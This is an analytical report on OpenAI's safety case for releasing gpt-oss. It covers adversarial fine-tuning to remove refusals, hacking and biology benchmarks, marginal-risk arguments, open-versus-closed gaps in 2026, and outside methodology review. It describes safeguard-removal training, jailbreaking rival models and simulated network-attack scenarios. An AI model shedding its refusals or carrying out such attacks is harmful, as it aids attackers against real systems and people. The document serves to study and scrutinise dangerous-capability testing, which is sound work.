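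OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. In the standard calculation, a challenge solved once in 16 attempts scores 75%, because that is the chance that 12 attempts picked at random include the successful one. A challenge solved twice scores 95%. A model that usually fails can therefore get a high pass@12. This makes sense for a safety test because an attacker can often retry.

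The training probably had so little effect because there were no refusals to remove and the model's main weaknesses, such as poor time management, weren't specific to hacking. Reinforcement learning also needs both good and bad attempts to compare. The model learns little from a challenge it always solves or never solves, so fewer than 264 of the training challenges may have been useful.

OpenAI had no measured human score for cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues expected that a professional could solve most of the hacking challenges and all the practice networks. They treat a poor result as strong evidence that a model lacks the skills for an attack, but don't treat a good result as proof of High capability. This is reasonable, because a competition puzzle has a known solution and nobody is defending the system. But it makes a 3-point gap between the model and o3 hard to interpret. The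 gap could easily be noise, since they say some of their scores have confidence intervals several points wide, especially in cybersecurity.

### Retrying until an attack works

An attacker doesn't have to stop at 12 attempts. To estimate how many a weaker model would need, Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula to the results on the professional challenges:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^a))

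Here k is the number of attempts and p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The exponent a accounts for correlation between attempts. If a is 1, the attempts are independent. If a is below 1, retries tend to fail for the same reasons as earlier attempts, so each one adds less to the overall chance of success.

From the fitted curve, Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75%. They don't give the values of p and a. Suppose p is 10%. To reach 75%, the chance that everything fails has to fall to 25%:

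0.9^(k^a) = 0.25, so k^a = ln 0.25 / ln 0.9 ≈ 13.2

With independent attempts, k would be 13.2, so 14 attempts would be enough. If the true number is 367, then

a = ln 13.2 / ln 367 ≈ 0.44

In this example, 367 real attempts are worth about 13 independent ones. The table shows how quickly the two cases separate.

| Attempts | Independent (a = 1) | Correlated (a ≈ 0.44) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
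| 12 | 72% | 27% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 54% |
| 367 | almost 100% | 75% |

The 10% is only an illustration. With p at 20%, a would have to be about 0.31 to give the same 367 attempts.

A likely cause of the low exponent is that the challenges differ in difficulty. The model may solve some almost every time and others never, and retrying helps only with those in between. This also makes the estimate of 367 attempts less reliable, because the formula assumes that enough attempts can reach any score, which is false if the model can't solve some challenges at all. If the curve rests on about 16 attempts per challenge, as in the card, the estimate also extrapolates to more than twenty times that number.

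The estimate of 367 attempts also depends on the choice of 75% as the target. In a caption, Wallace and colleagues put professional human performance at 50% and say that reaching it would take hundreds of attempts, which is hard to reconcile with their formula. Going from 50% to 75% halves the failure rate, which doubles k^a whatever the value of p. If 75% takes 367 attempts, 50% takes at most about 184, and only about 75 in the example above. The fine-tuned model may therefore have been closer to professional performance, by OpenAI's own definition, than the figure of 367 suggests.

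Whether an attacker can make that many attempts depends on the target. Someone searching open-source code for vulnerabilities on their own computer can retry as many times as they can pay for. Wallace and colleagues expect that needing hundreds of attempts would deter people trying to go unnoticed on a live system, where each failure may set off an alarm.

They also tested a method they call internal best-of-k, in which the model proposed several possible commands at every step and chose the one it thought best. This produced only minor gains. The model had to recognise a good step before seeing where it led, whereas with repeated attempts the correct flag shows which attempt worked. Poor judgement about which approaches to pursue was also one of the model's main weaknesses.

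### Five practice networks

OpenAI's hardest cybersecurity test, the cyber range, asks the model to carry out a whole operation in a simulated network. The model has to plan the attack, find the weaknesses and combine them. OpenAI used five scenarios and rated all but the first as light:

- In an online shop, the model has to move between several machines, using leaked passwords and a flaw that lets it send commands to the shop's database.
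- In a small network, it has to turn limited access into wider control by exploiting a misconfiguration.
- It has to set up a channel for sending commands to an isolated machine, despite network rules that make this difficult.
- It has to get login details for a cloud service out of a badly written web server, then use them to change a network rule and reach the target.
- It has to follow a fixed chain of weaknesses that includes planting harmful content in a shared location.

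All the models scored zero when working unaided. OpenAI ran each test 30 times. If that means 30 attempts at each network, a model's true success rate on any single network could still be as high as about 10%, since a model with that rate would fail all 30 attempts about 4% of the time. Across all five networks, the 150 failures would make an average success rate above 2% unlikely.

gpt-oss's score of zero is OpenAI's best evidence that the model was below High in cybersecurity. One route to High is automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, and gpt-oss failed on networks simpler than a real company's. But the test can't measure how far below the threshold the model was, because a model that completes nine steps out of ten gets the same zero as one that fails at the first. o3 also scored zero, so the test can't show whether gpt-oss was weaker than o3 at this kind of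 work.

### Where the card and the paper disagree

OpenAI published the card and the paper together, but they differ on several of these results.

| Result | Model card | Research paper | Could different checkpoints explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% on ProtocolQA | consensus of the experts | 80th-percentile expert | no, since it is a human score |
| Best model on tacit knowledge | o3 | fine-tuned gpt-oss, by one point | yes |
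| Practice networks with hints | no model solved any | zero "unless they were given hints" | not fully |
| Average human score in virology | 40% | 22% | no, since the tests differ |

The paper's description of the 54% as an 80th percentile is probably right. OpenAI also used an 80th percentile for TroubleshootingBench, and it is unclear what a consensus would mean for short written answers, which have no fixed choices to count. With 19 scientists, the 80th percentile falls between the fourth- and fifth-best scores. The choice of description doesn't affect the conclusion about gpt-oss, which scored below the median. It would matter for a model that scored 50%, which is below a group consensus of 54% but could still be better than most of the individual scientists if 54% is the 80th percentile.

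The safest reading of the tacit knowledge results is that the fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 were level. A change of one or two points between the paper's near-final copy and the card's release version would be enough to reverse their order, and chance alone could also reverse it.

The disagreement about the runs with hints, in which OpenAI gave the model a rough plan of the attack, is harder to explain. The paper's sentence covers all the models, including o3, and using a different checkpoint of gpt-oss couldn't have changed o3's result. OpenAI may have updated the networks or the scoring between the two sets of runs, but neither document mentions that.

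A skilled attacker can supply a plan, so it matters whether the models could finish an operation once someone had outlined it. If they could, they might save that person a lot of work even though they couldn't act alone. If they failed even with a plan, the case for "below High" is stronger. Wallace and colleagues list underusing hints among the model's common failures, so hints can't have worked reliably.

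The 22% expert average in virology comes from the original VCT, which includes images, but the models in the paper answered only the 101 questions that work without them. Those questions may be easier or harder than the rest, so the paper has no exact human baseline for them.

### What has happened to the o3 yardstick

Staying below o3 was reassuring only because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. In biology, OpenAI was already treating a newer model, ChatGPT agent, as High, but Wallace and colleagues didn't compare the fine-tuned gpt-oss with it. Scores for both o3 and ChatGPT agent would have given readers a better idea of how close the fine-tuned model was to High, because OpenAI placed them on opposite sides of that threshold.

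Later models do much better than the ones in that comparison. SecureBio more recently ran its four tests on an unreleased model. On the virology test, the model beat every model SecureBio had previously tested. On the pathogen and molecular biology tests, only Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 did better after SecureBio corrected for refusals. On World-class Biology, it beat every model from developers other than OpenAI.

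Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on the pathogen and molecular biology tests, so SecureBio had to estimate their ability from the questions they did answer. Those questions may not be typical, since a model is more likely to refuse the ones closest to real harm. OpenAI avoided this problem in 2025 by using an anti-refusal copy of o3. Outside testers can't make such a copy of a closed model.

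For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues placed even OpenAI's most capable released models, o3 and ChatGPT agent, well below High. They made that judgement in August 2025, and OpenAI has since released several newer generations of models. The comparison with o3 still describes gpt-oss as OpenAI tested it. But a new open-weight model could now score slightly below the best closed ones and still be High, so the same argument wouldn't work for it. Wallace and colleagues also warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

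## Whether the release added to what open models could already do

OpenAI's second argument for releasing gpt-oss didn't depend on o3. People could already download other capable open-weight models. If those models could help someone create a biological threat about as well as gpt-oss, withholding gpt-oss would provide very little protection.

### The argument and its limits

The argument in the model card and the research paper has two premises and a conclusion:

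1. A developer should judge the harm from a release by what it adds to what people can already do.
2. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, at least one other open model scores at or near the level of gpt-oss.
3. So releasing gpt-oss does not significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

The conclusion that the release adds little risk assumes that test scores capture everything that makes a model useful to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues concede that they treated scores as the only factor. They write that models could also differ in how easy they are to run and fine-tune, or in how often they hallucinate. gpt-oss has half as many parameters as Qwen 3 Thinking, a rival from the Chinese company Alibaba, and uses less than a quarter as many for each token, so an attacker could run and retrain it more cheaply. But it also gets a lot of facts wrong, which could make it less useful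 to a novice, who might not notice the errors.

The comparison with open models covers only biology. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3, so they have no evidence on whether it was better at hacking than other open models. Their argument there relies on gpt-oss being well below the High threshold.

Wallace and colleagues put extra emphasis on marginal risk because OpenAI can't correct a poor estimate after an open release. Comparing gpt-oss with rival models makes sense even for a permanent decision, because those models' weights are permanent too. An attacker who has Qwen 3 Thinking today can still use it in ten years, and withholding gpt-oss wouldn't change that. This reasoning holds only to the extent that the rival models match gpt-oss, since any capability it adds is just as permanent.

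### Rivals that arrived during the testing

OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, released in May 2025. SecureBio used the same model for comparison because it was the most capable open model at the time, and found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Based on that comparison alone, OpenAI would have had to describe gpt-oss as somewhat ahead of the best open model in biology.

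While OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to its comparison and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, dates the July version of Qwen 3 Thinking to 25 July, eleven days before gpt-oss came out. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss in June, as it originally planned, the model could have been a noticeable advance, but by August it was unremarkable, even though it was no safer.

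SecureBio finished its analysis before the two new models appeared and never ran its tests on them, so OpenAI settled the question with its own comparison.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss was still the most capable open model overall in OpenAI's biology tests, though usually by a small margin. It scored about the same as Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. On the long-form questions about biological threats, all three rival models were within the margin of error of gpt-oss. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with whichever rival did best on each test, which is fair because an attacker can use a different model for each task.

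TroubleshootingBench, the set of unpublished lab procedures, was the clear exception. Both the released gpt-oss and the fine-tuned version did significantly better than the rivals there, though gpt-oss still scored below the expert threshold. Each test counts equally in OpenAI's claim about "most" tests, but the finding that gpt-oss was below High depended most on its weakness at debugging lab procedures, the one skill in which it clearly led other open models. In the card, OpenAI answers "no" to whether the release significantly advances the frontier. Wallace and colleagues write more cautiously that it may add a small amount of new capability, which fits the results better.

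By a rough outside measure, gpt-oss-120b doesn't appear to have been ahead of its rivals in general ability. It scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, compared with 142.2 for DeepSeek R1-0528 and 145.8 for the July Qwen 3 Thinking. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the index measures general ability in the released models, not biology in a fine-tuned one.

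### Which way the comparison is biased

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology but tested the rival models as released. It also gave gpt-oss a browser, which the rivals mostly lacked. Both differences make gpt-oss look further ahead than it was, so they exaggerate the marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated what the rivals could do in the worst case, and say they didn't have the capacity to fine-tune every model. They expect most differences in set-up to favour gpt-oss, so they argue that a rival that still does better really is more capable.

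That reply works when a rival matches or beats gpt-oss, but it doesn't settle whether gpt-oss's lead is real when it scores higher. The lead on TroubleshootingBench probably was real, because the released gpt-oss also had it without any of the extra biology training, and browsing should help less with procedures that aren't online.

Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate what a browser would add to a rival model. SecureBio tested DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser, and OpenAI tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product. Neither test is ideal, because DeepSeek's browsing results are uncertain and Perplexity had only implied that its product was a version of DeepSeek R1.

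Refusals probably bias the result in the same direction. The rival models also refused some of the long-form questions, so OpenAI used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get answers. A jailbroken model may give worse answers than one retrained to comply.

Noise on such small tests could hide a real lead for gpt-oss. On ProtocolQA, two models scoring near 40% might have to differ by as much as 13 percentage points for the gap to be clear. OpenAI also never defines "near" or says how large an advance must be to count as significant.

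The paper and the card also make different claims about rival models. Wallace and colleagues find that, on most tests, another open model scores at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without browsing. This is the most even comparison, but an attacker wouldn't use that version. The argument about attackers therefore depends on the card's stronger claim that, on most tests, an unmodified rival comes close to the *fine-tuned* gpt-oss.

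### How small releases can add up

Wallace and colleagues raise the main objection to the argument themselves. If every developer shows only that its model is slightly better than the last one, a series of open releases could reach High or Critical without any single release making a large jump.

Judging each release by how much it adds to existing open models loosens the standard as models improve, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose High corresponds to a score of 100 and the best open model scores 80. A developer releases a model that scores 83 and correctly describes the difference as small. If later developers each add three points and truthfully make the same argument, the seventh model scores 101, which is above the High threshold.

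Epoch AI's scores show what such a series looks like in practice. All five models in the table have open weights.

| Model | Released | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

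No step between consecutive models is larger than 3.6 points, and each model's interval overlaps with the next one's, but the intervals for the first and last models don't overlap. In eleven months, the score rose by 9.4 points, slightly more than the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These scores measure general ability, so the danger may not have risen at the same rate, but they show that every one of these releases could have passed a test of marginal risk.

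### Absolute risk or marginal risk

The best argument for judging a release by its marginal risk is that withholding a model has drawbacks. Researchers go without a model they could study, and companies go without one they could run privately. If an attacker can download something just as good, withholding the model makes nobody safer. People may also turn to models from developers that test less.

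The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in 2026. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. If he is right, counting only what a release gives attackers overstates the harm.

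Papadatos, of the AI risk organisation SaferAI, considers this overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. This is a reason to judge a capability by its absolute level, because a hospital's exposure depends on everything attackers can do, however little the latest model added.

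Wallace and colleagues want developers to consider both a model's own capability level and how it compares with existing models. But the comparison is reassuring only if the existing models are themselves safe enough. If OpenAI had been wrong and the fine-tuned gpt-oss had reached High, rivals with similar scores would also have been at or near High, and the comparison would still have favoured release. So the decision has to rest on the finding that gpt-oss was below High, which the comparison can support to some extent but can't replace.

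### How far open models trail closed ones in late 2026

gpt-oss is no longer near the front of the open models, and the best of them now trail the best closed models by months. The estimates depend on the skill and the test.

Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the frontier in general ability by three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found that the best open models trailed by 4 to 7 months in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got similar results for GLM-5.2 in July, described in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The latest figure, for GLM-5.3, comes from a list of research on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

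| Source | Skill | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general | about 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | general | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | hacking | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | hacking | 6–7 months |

These figures don't establish a clear trend, because the organisations use different tests and each new release moves the result. The true gap may also be larger. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference could arise because testers use outside companies to run open models, and those companies may run them badly.

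AISI's range of 4 to 7 months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. Open models can also be much cheaper to run, which matters to an attacker who can retry. A long attempt on a network cost about $85 with either Opus model, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

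AISI sees the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. This suggests also judging a release by whether it shortens that time. gpt-oss probably didn't, since Epoch AI places it below two other open models, R1-0528 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

### Whether an open model has reached High

There appears to be no public finding that an open-weight model has reached High. High is a level in OpenAI's own framework, which neither AISI nor CAISI uses to rate models.

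In cybersecurity, though, the best open models are now close enough to make the question serious. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had treated as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. The evidence from longer attacks is weaker. An attack on one of AISI's simulated networks requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3, a newer open model, reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models, according to NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The network has no active defenders, so a real company should be harder to attack. A year earlier, gpt-oss had failed every attempt at OpenAI's smaller practice networks.

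Epoch AI reported a more worrying result in October 2026. GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. To count as High by this route, a model would have to find such flaws as well as exploit them. Here the published fixes pointed to the flaws, so GLM-5.3 mainly showed that it could exploit them.

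Much less is known about the gap between open and closed models in biology, the field in which OpenAI argued that gpt-oss would add little to what open models could already do. None of the estimates above measures biology separately, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields. The best closed models have improved in biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models now do better than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting lab work, the skill gpt-oss lacked. In April 2026, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 beat every expert score on its question sets. If open models trail by months in biology, as they do in other fields, some may already have passed the test that gpt-oss failed.

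### What other developers publish

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported pre-release adversarial fine-tuning tests. If they are right, Meta, Google, Mistral and the Chinese developers had published none for a frontier open model by then. Wallace and colleagues had cited Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples of releases that relied on refusal rates.

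Z.ai published even less about GLM-5.2. CAISI notes that the company reported no results on hacking ability or safeguards, although GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it came out. In CAISI's tests, it refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused the ten tasks that involved building an exploit. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than US models did, though that test did not check whether the answers were correct.

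Z.ai was more cautious with its next model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Z.ai also advertised those skills. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, in Z.ai's own tests, only two US models did better at developing exploits. The delay shows that a Chinese developer will postpone an open release over safety concerns. It is less clear whether Z.ai fine-tuned the model as an attacker would.

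Government testing hasn't filled the gap. CAISI didn't test any version of GLM-5.2 that had been trained not to refuse requests, and AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models. Both warn that their results may therefore understate what the models can do. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models also excluded open models, at least as of August 2026, according to The Next Web.

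The lack of such tests also weakens the marginal argument. Using it properly requires knowing what rival models can do after an attacker has fine-tuned them, and OpenAI couldn't afford to test this for three models. If each developer published worst-case results for its own releases, the next developer would have a baseline.

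## What outside reviewers examined and what they could not

OpenAI designed the worst-case tests, ran them and judged the results with a release already planned. It asked two outside organisations, METR and SecureBio, and one individual, Daniel Kang, to criticise its method. Kang is a computer scientist who has co-written papers on AI agents that exploit software vulnerabilities. In the launch announcement, OpenAI calls the reviewers "three independent expert groups".

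### What a methodology review can catch

A methodology review examines how a developer tests its model, without rerunning the tests. The table compares it with other kinds of outside assessment, using definitions from the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The forum is an industry association that includes OpenAI.

| Kind of assessment | What the outsider does | Who did it for gpt-oss before release |
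|---|---|---|
| Methodology review | examines whether the tests measure what they should | METR, SecureBio and Kang |
| Replication | runs the developer's tests again | nobody, as far as OpenAI reports |
| Holistic review | checks whether the evidence supports the safety conclusion | OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Independent testing | applies its own tests to the model | SecureBio, in biology only |

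A reviewer reading a test plan might notice that a hacking test rewards puzzle-solving more than real attacks, or that a test is so hard that even a dangerous model would fail it. But the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that reviewing a plan can't catch mistakes that emerge only when someone runs the tests. For example, the plan wouldn't show that a grader had marked correct answers wrong.

The forum suggests that confirming the developer's work may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, while a model near one might also benefit from independent testing. It considers replication helpful when a developer reports that a model fell just below a threshold. By that standard, the biology results needed more than a methodology review, because the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on several tests and METR considered o3 close to High. SecureBio's testing partly met this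 need.

Three months after the release, OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) why it had asked outsiders to criticise its worst-case fine-tuning experiments rather than repeat them. Few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for such fine-tuning, so the company thought outsiders would contribute more as critics. For GPT-5, by contrast, outside organisations ran their own tests on early versions of the model. Those working on biology and cybersecurity also received versions without the usual safety measures.

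This is a good reason not to ask a small non-profit to do its own fine-tuning, but it doesn't explain why nobody outside OpenAI tested the cybersecurity version OpenAI had already made. Running a finished model takes far less computing than training it, and SecureBio was able to test the biology version. OpenAI also had outside hacking specialists available, since the company Irregular assessed GPT-5.

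### What the reviewers saw

The reviewers received an early draft of the research paper, non-public details of the training data and tasks, and results from an earlier trial in which OpenAI had fine-tuned a different model, o4-mini. METR also lists transcripts of the fine-tuned o4-mini taking the tests. The reviewers then questioned the researchers for an hour.

OpenAI took the reviewers' recommendations into account when it ran its experiments on gpt-oss-120b, so the reviewers could influence the experiments rather than only criticise them afterwards. They made these recommendations from the results of another model, o4-mini, which was a sensible stand-in because it is about as capable as gpt-oss-120b. But o4-mini's transcripts couldn't show how gpt-oss failed. Wallace and colleagues write that the hacking version mostly failed through poor time management and badly handled tools. Readers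 have only OpenAI's account of those attempts.

OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. A suggestion had to concern catastrophic risk and propose either a better way to draw out dangerous capabilities or an additional test. It also had to be feasible within 14 business days, using data OpenAI could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also allowed suggestions for reducing the risk, which is why METR made one.

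The time limit ruled out some of the most informative experiments. To study novices in a laboratory, for example, researchers would have to recruit people, train them in safety and wait for cells to grow. Collecting a large set of real laboratory mistakes, or training the model on a large amount of new biology text, would probably also have taken too long. The reviewers could improve the tests OpenAI had chosen but had little opportunity to ask for a different kind of evidence.

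### How many recommendations OpenAI adopted

In the model card, OpenAI reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations in total. It acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked as urgent. METR made 17 of the recommendations and marked six as urgent. Seven of METR's recommendations were about elicitation, six were about additional tests, three were requests for information and one was about reducing the risk.

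According to METR, OpenAI indicated in the card that it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. The card gives no separate count for METR, and METR's table adds up to eight. The difference is probably due to METR's request for clear criteria for High capability, which OpenAI lists as implemented but METR considers only partly addressed and leaves out of its total.

The pooled figures have another problem. The table uses OpenAI's more generous count for METR and subtracts it from the total.

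| | All reviewers | METR | Left for SecureBio and Kang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 22 | 17 | 5 |
| Marked urgent | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Acted on | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Urgent and acted on | 9 | 6 | 3 |

SecureBio and Kang can't have made only five recommendations if six of theirs were urgent. The most likely explanation is that two reviewers made the same suggestion and OpenAI counted it once. Suppose SecureBio and Kang made six recommendations, all urgent, and OpenAI adopted three. If one of those three matched a suggestion that METR had made without marking it urgent, all the totals in the table would be correct. This is a guess, because OpenAI doesn't identify who recommended what.

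OpenAI adopted half of the outside reviewers' recommendations and three-quarters of the urgent ones. Of METR's recommendations, it adopted five of the seven on elicitation but only two of the six on additional tests. The 14-day limit doesn't fully explain this difference, since OpenAI had set the limit to exclude recommendations that would take longer to carry out.

The card explains why OpenAI declined the three urgent recommendations but gives no reasons for declining the other eight, so readers can't assess those decisions. METR says it received explanations for all of its own rejected recommendations, but neither METR nor OpenAI published them.

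### What the reviewers changed

The most important changes concerned protocol debugging, the skill that kept gpt-oss below the experts. METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, a set of questions about faulty lab procedures. An earlier version of the test had overestimated how well models did, so OpenAI fixed it and reran every model. Although a correction that lowers scores just before a release deserves some suspicion, this one applied to all the models. It also blocked o3 from websites that might have held the answers, which made o3 a fairer comparison.

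OpenAI also built TroubleshootingBench, its set of unpublished lab procedures, in response to the review. gpt-oss scored below the experts, which helped OpenAI's case on absolute risk, but it scored clearly above other open models, which weakened the case on marginal risk.

METR also wanted the model to train on material more like ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added the protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. In the card's appendix, OpenAI gives the purpose as "to confirm no harmful uplift". This is an odd description of an experiment in which OpenAI should have been trying to raise the score as far as possible, though the training seems to have been a real attempt to do so.

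Some other changes were less complete than they look in the card:

- OpenAI lists an update of its virology test to the latest version, with 322 questions, as implemented. Wallace and colleagues used the updated test, in its text-only form, but the card's own virology results still come from a set of 350 questions.
- METR asked what OpenAI assumed about attackers with few resources. In the paper, Wallace and colleagues describe a single attacker with a budget that could run to millions of dollars. The results for the anti-refusal version give some idea of what a poorer attacker could do, but OpenAI put off estimating the costs.
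- METR wanted graphs of how scores rise with more computing at test time, for both biology and cybersecurity. It found them for one test and counted the item as done. The paper does include a similar curve for the hacking challenges, but nothing comparable for protocol debugging.

The separate results for a model trained only to stop refusing also answer one of METR's urgent requests.

### The three urgent recommendations OpenAI declined

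None of the three matches an item on METR's urgent list, so they presumably came from SecureBio or Kang.

One reviewer wanted OpenAI to run every test with best-of-N scaffolding, in which the model produces several answers and a selection step picks the best. OpenAI replied that it had partly done such experiments elsewhere and expected little more from a full rerun. The published results partly support this. Picking the best of several commands barely helped with hacking, and majority voting didn't help with the tacit knowledge questions. But neither experiment covered protocol debugging, where a model might propose several possible faults and then recognise the right one. Best-of-N could have mattered most on that test, because a higher score there could have changed OpenAI's conclusion.

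A reviewer also proposed removing ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it measures something the other tests don't and that broader changes to the criteria were out of scope. The first reason is sound, since a flawed test of an important skill is usually better than none. Keeping the test also favoured release, because gpt-oss and o3 had done well on most of the other biology tests. Without ProtocolQA, the case that they were below High would have rested mainly on TroubleshootingBench, which was new and small.

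The remaining proposal was to measure what an open model adds for an attacker who also uses closed ones. The attacker could put every question to a stronger closed model and turn to gpt-oss only when that model refused. The reviewer suggested scoring closed models with refusals counted as zero, then replacing the refusals with the open model's answers. OpenAI declined because closed models rarely refuse its test questions, most of which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, so there would be few refusals to replace.

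Closed models generally don't refuse the test questions, but this offers little reassurance because they do refuse openly dangerous requests, which are what an attacker would need gpt-oss for. OpenAI acknowledged that closed models also refuse one set of test questions, the long-form ones about creating a biological threat. It could have tried the comparison on that set.

### What counts as High

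METR's main unresolved concern is that OpenAI hasn't published what a model must do to count as High. METR asked for clear criteria and a justification of them, including the reasons for using ProtocolQA. OpenAI explained that ProtocolQA measures error detection in a way its other tests can't. It answered the request for criteria by saying that it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more".

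METR raised the matter again after reading the published paper, and OpenAI replied that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High in biology and chemistry. When METR published its account in October 2025, OpenAI had not shared the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

OpenAI discloses one relevant number in the card, an "indicative threshold" of 36.4% for TroubleshootingBench. But nobody outside the company knows how OpenAI combines the five biology tests, and the combined result can depend entirely on the method. The table applies some simple rules to the published results.

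| If High meant beating the experts on... | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b would be |
|---|---|
| at least one test | High |
| most tests, using the lower expert score for tacit knowledge (63%) | High |
| most tests, using the higher expert score (80%) | below High |
| every test | below High |

These rules are only illustrations. OpenAI can't have used either of the first two, because o3 would also have counted as High under them. In the card's appendix, OpenAI writes that it kept ProtocolQA as "a required component of the assessment". This could mean that a model must beat the experts at protocol debugging to count as High, in which case weakness in that one skill would keep it below the threshold. It could also just mean that OpenAI has to run the test.

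There are good arguments for a holistic judgement. No set of exam questions directly measures how much a model would help a novice, and tests sometimes turn out to be faulty. A strict rule based on the early version of ProtocolQA could have led to the wrong conclusion about gpt-oss. Developers could also tune their models to score just below a published threshold. METR notes that OpenAI's reply is consistent with the Preparedness Framework, under which test scores are evidence for a broader decision.

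OpenAI's first reply doesn't fully answer METR's question. In the paper, Wallace and colleagues refer to a holistic process when discussing the risk of releasing gpt-oss, which can reasonably depend on safeguards, but whether a model is High depends on its capabilities. OpenAI could explain which results would count as High and still weigh other evidence before deciding on a release.

OpenAI's claim that it pre-registered its thresholds is more reassuring in principle. Scientists pre-register a study by recording how they will judge the results before they see them, so that they can't adjust the standard to get the answer they want. If OpenAI did this, it constrained its own staff, but outsiders can't tell how strictly because they don't know when it registered the thresholds, whether it changed them when it added TroubleshootingBench, or what happens when a model exceeds only some of them.

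Ideally, METR would like developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. Because tests change, it suggests as a compromise that developers regularly update specific thresholds and share them with the public or outside reviewers before using them. OpenAI could have shared its gpt-oss thresholds with METR without publishing them, because METR was already bound by a nondisclosure agreement.

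### What METR could publish

METR worked under that agreement, which required it to send its post to OpenAI for review and approval. METR says it didn't change its conclusions, but it did make one material edit. Its discussion of the thresholds had described differences between the published paper and the earlier draft, and OpenAI asked it to remove that passage because the company treats the contents of drafts as confidential.

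Because METR disclosed the deletion, readers know that the two versions differed on something relevant to the thresholds. The change may have been trivial rewording, or OpenAI may have removed a useful explanation. The deletion concerned the one urgent item that METR considered unresolved, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI was hiding a bad result.

OpenAI has published sample terms from its contracts with outside assessors. One requires assessors to get written approval before publishing and treats any output from a non-public model as confidential. Wallace and colleagues never released their fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss. If the reviewers' contracts had the same term, anyone who tested those versions would still need OpenAI's permission to describe the results, even though gpt-oss itself is public.

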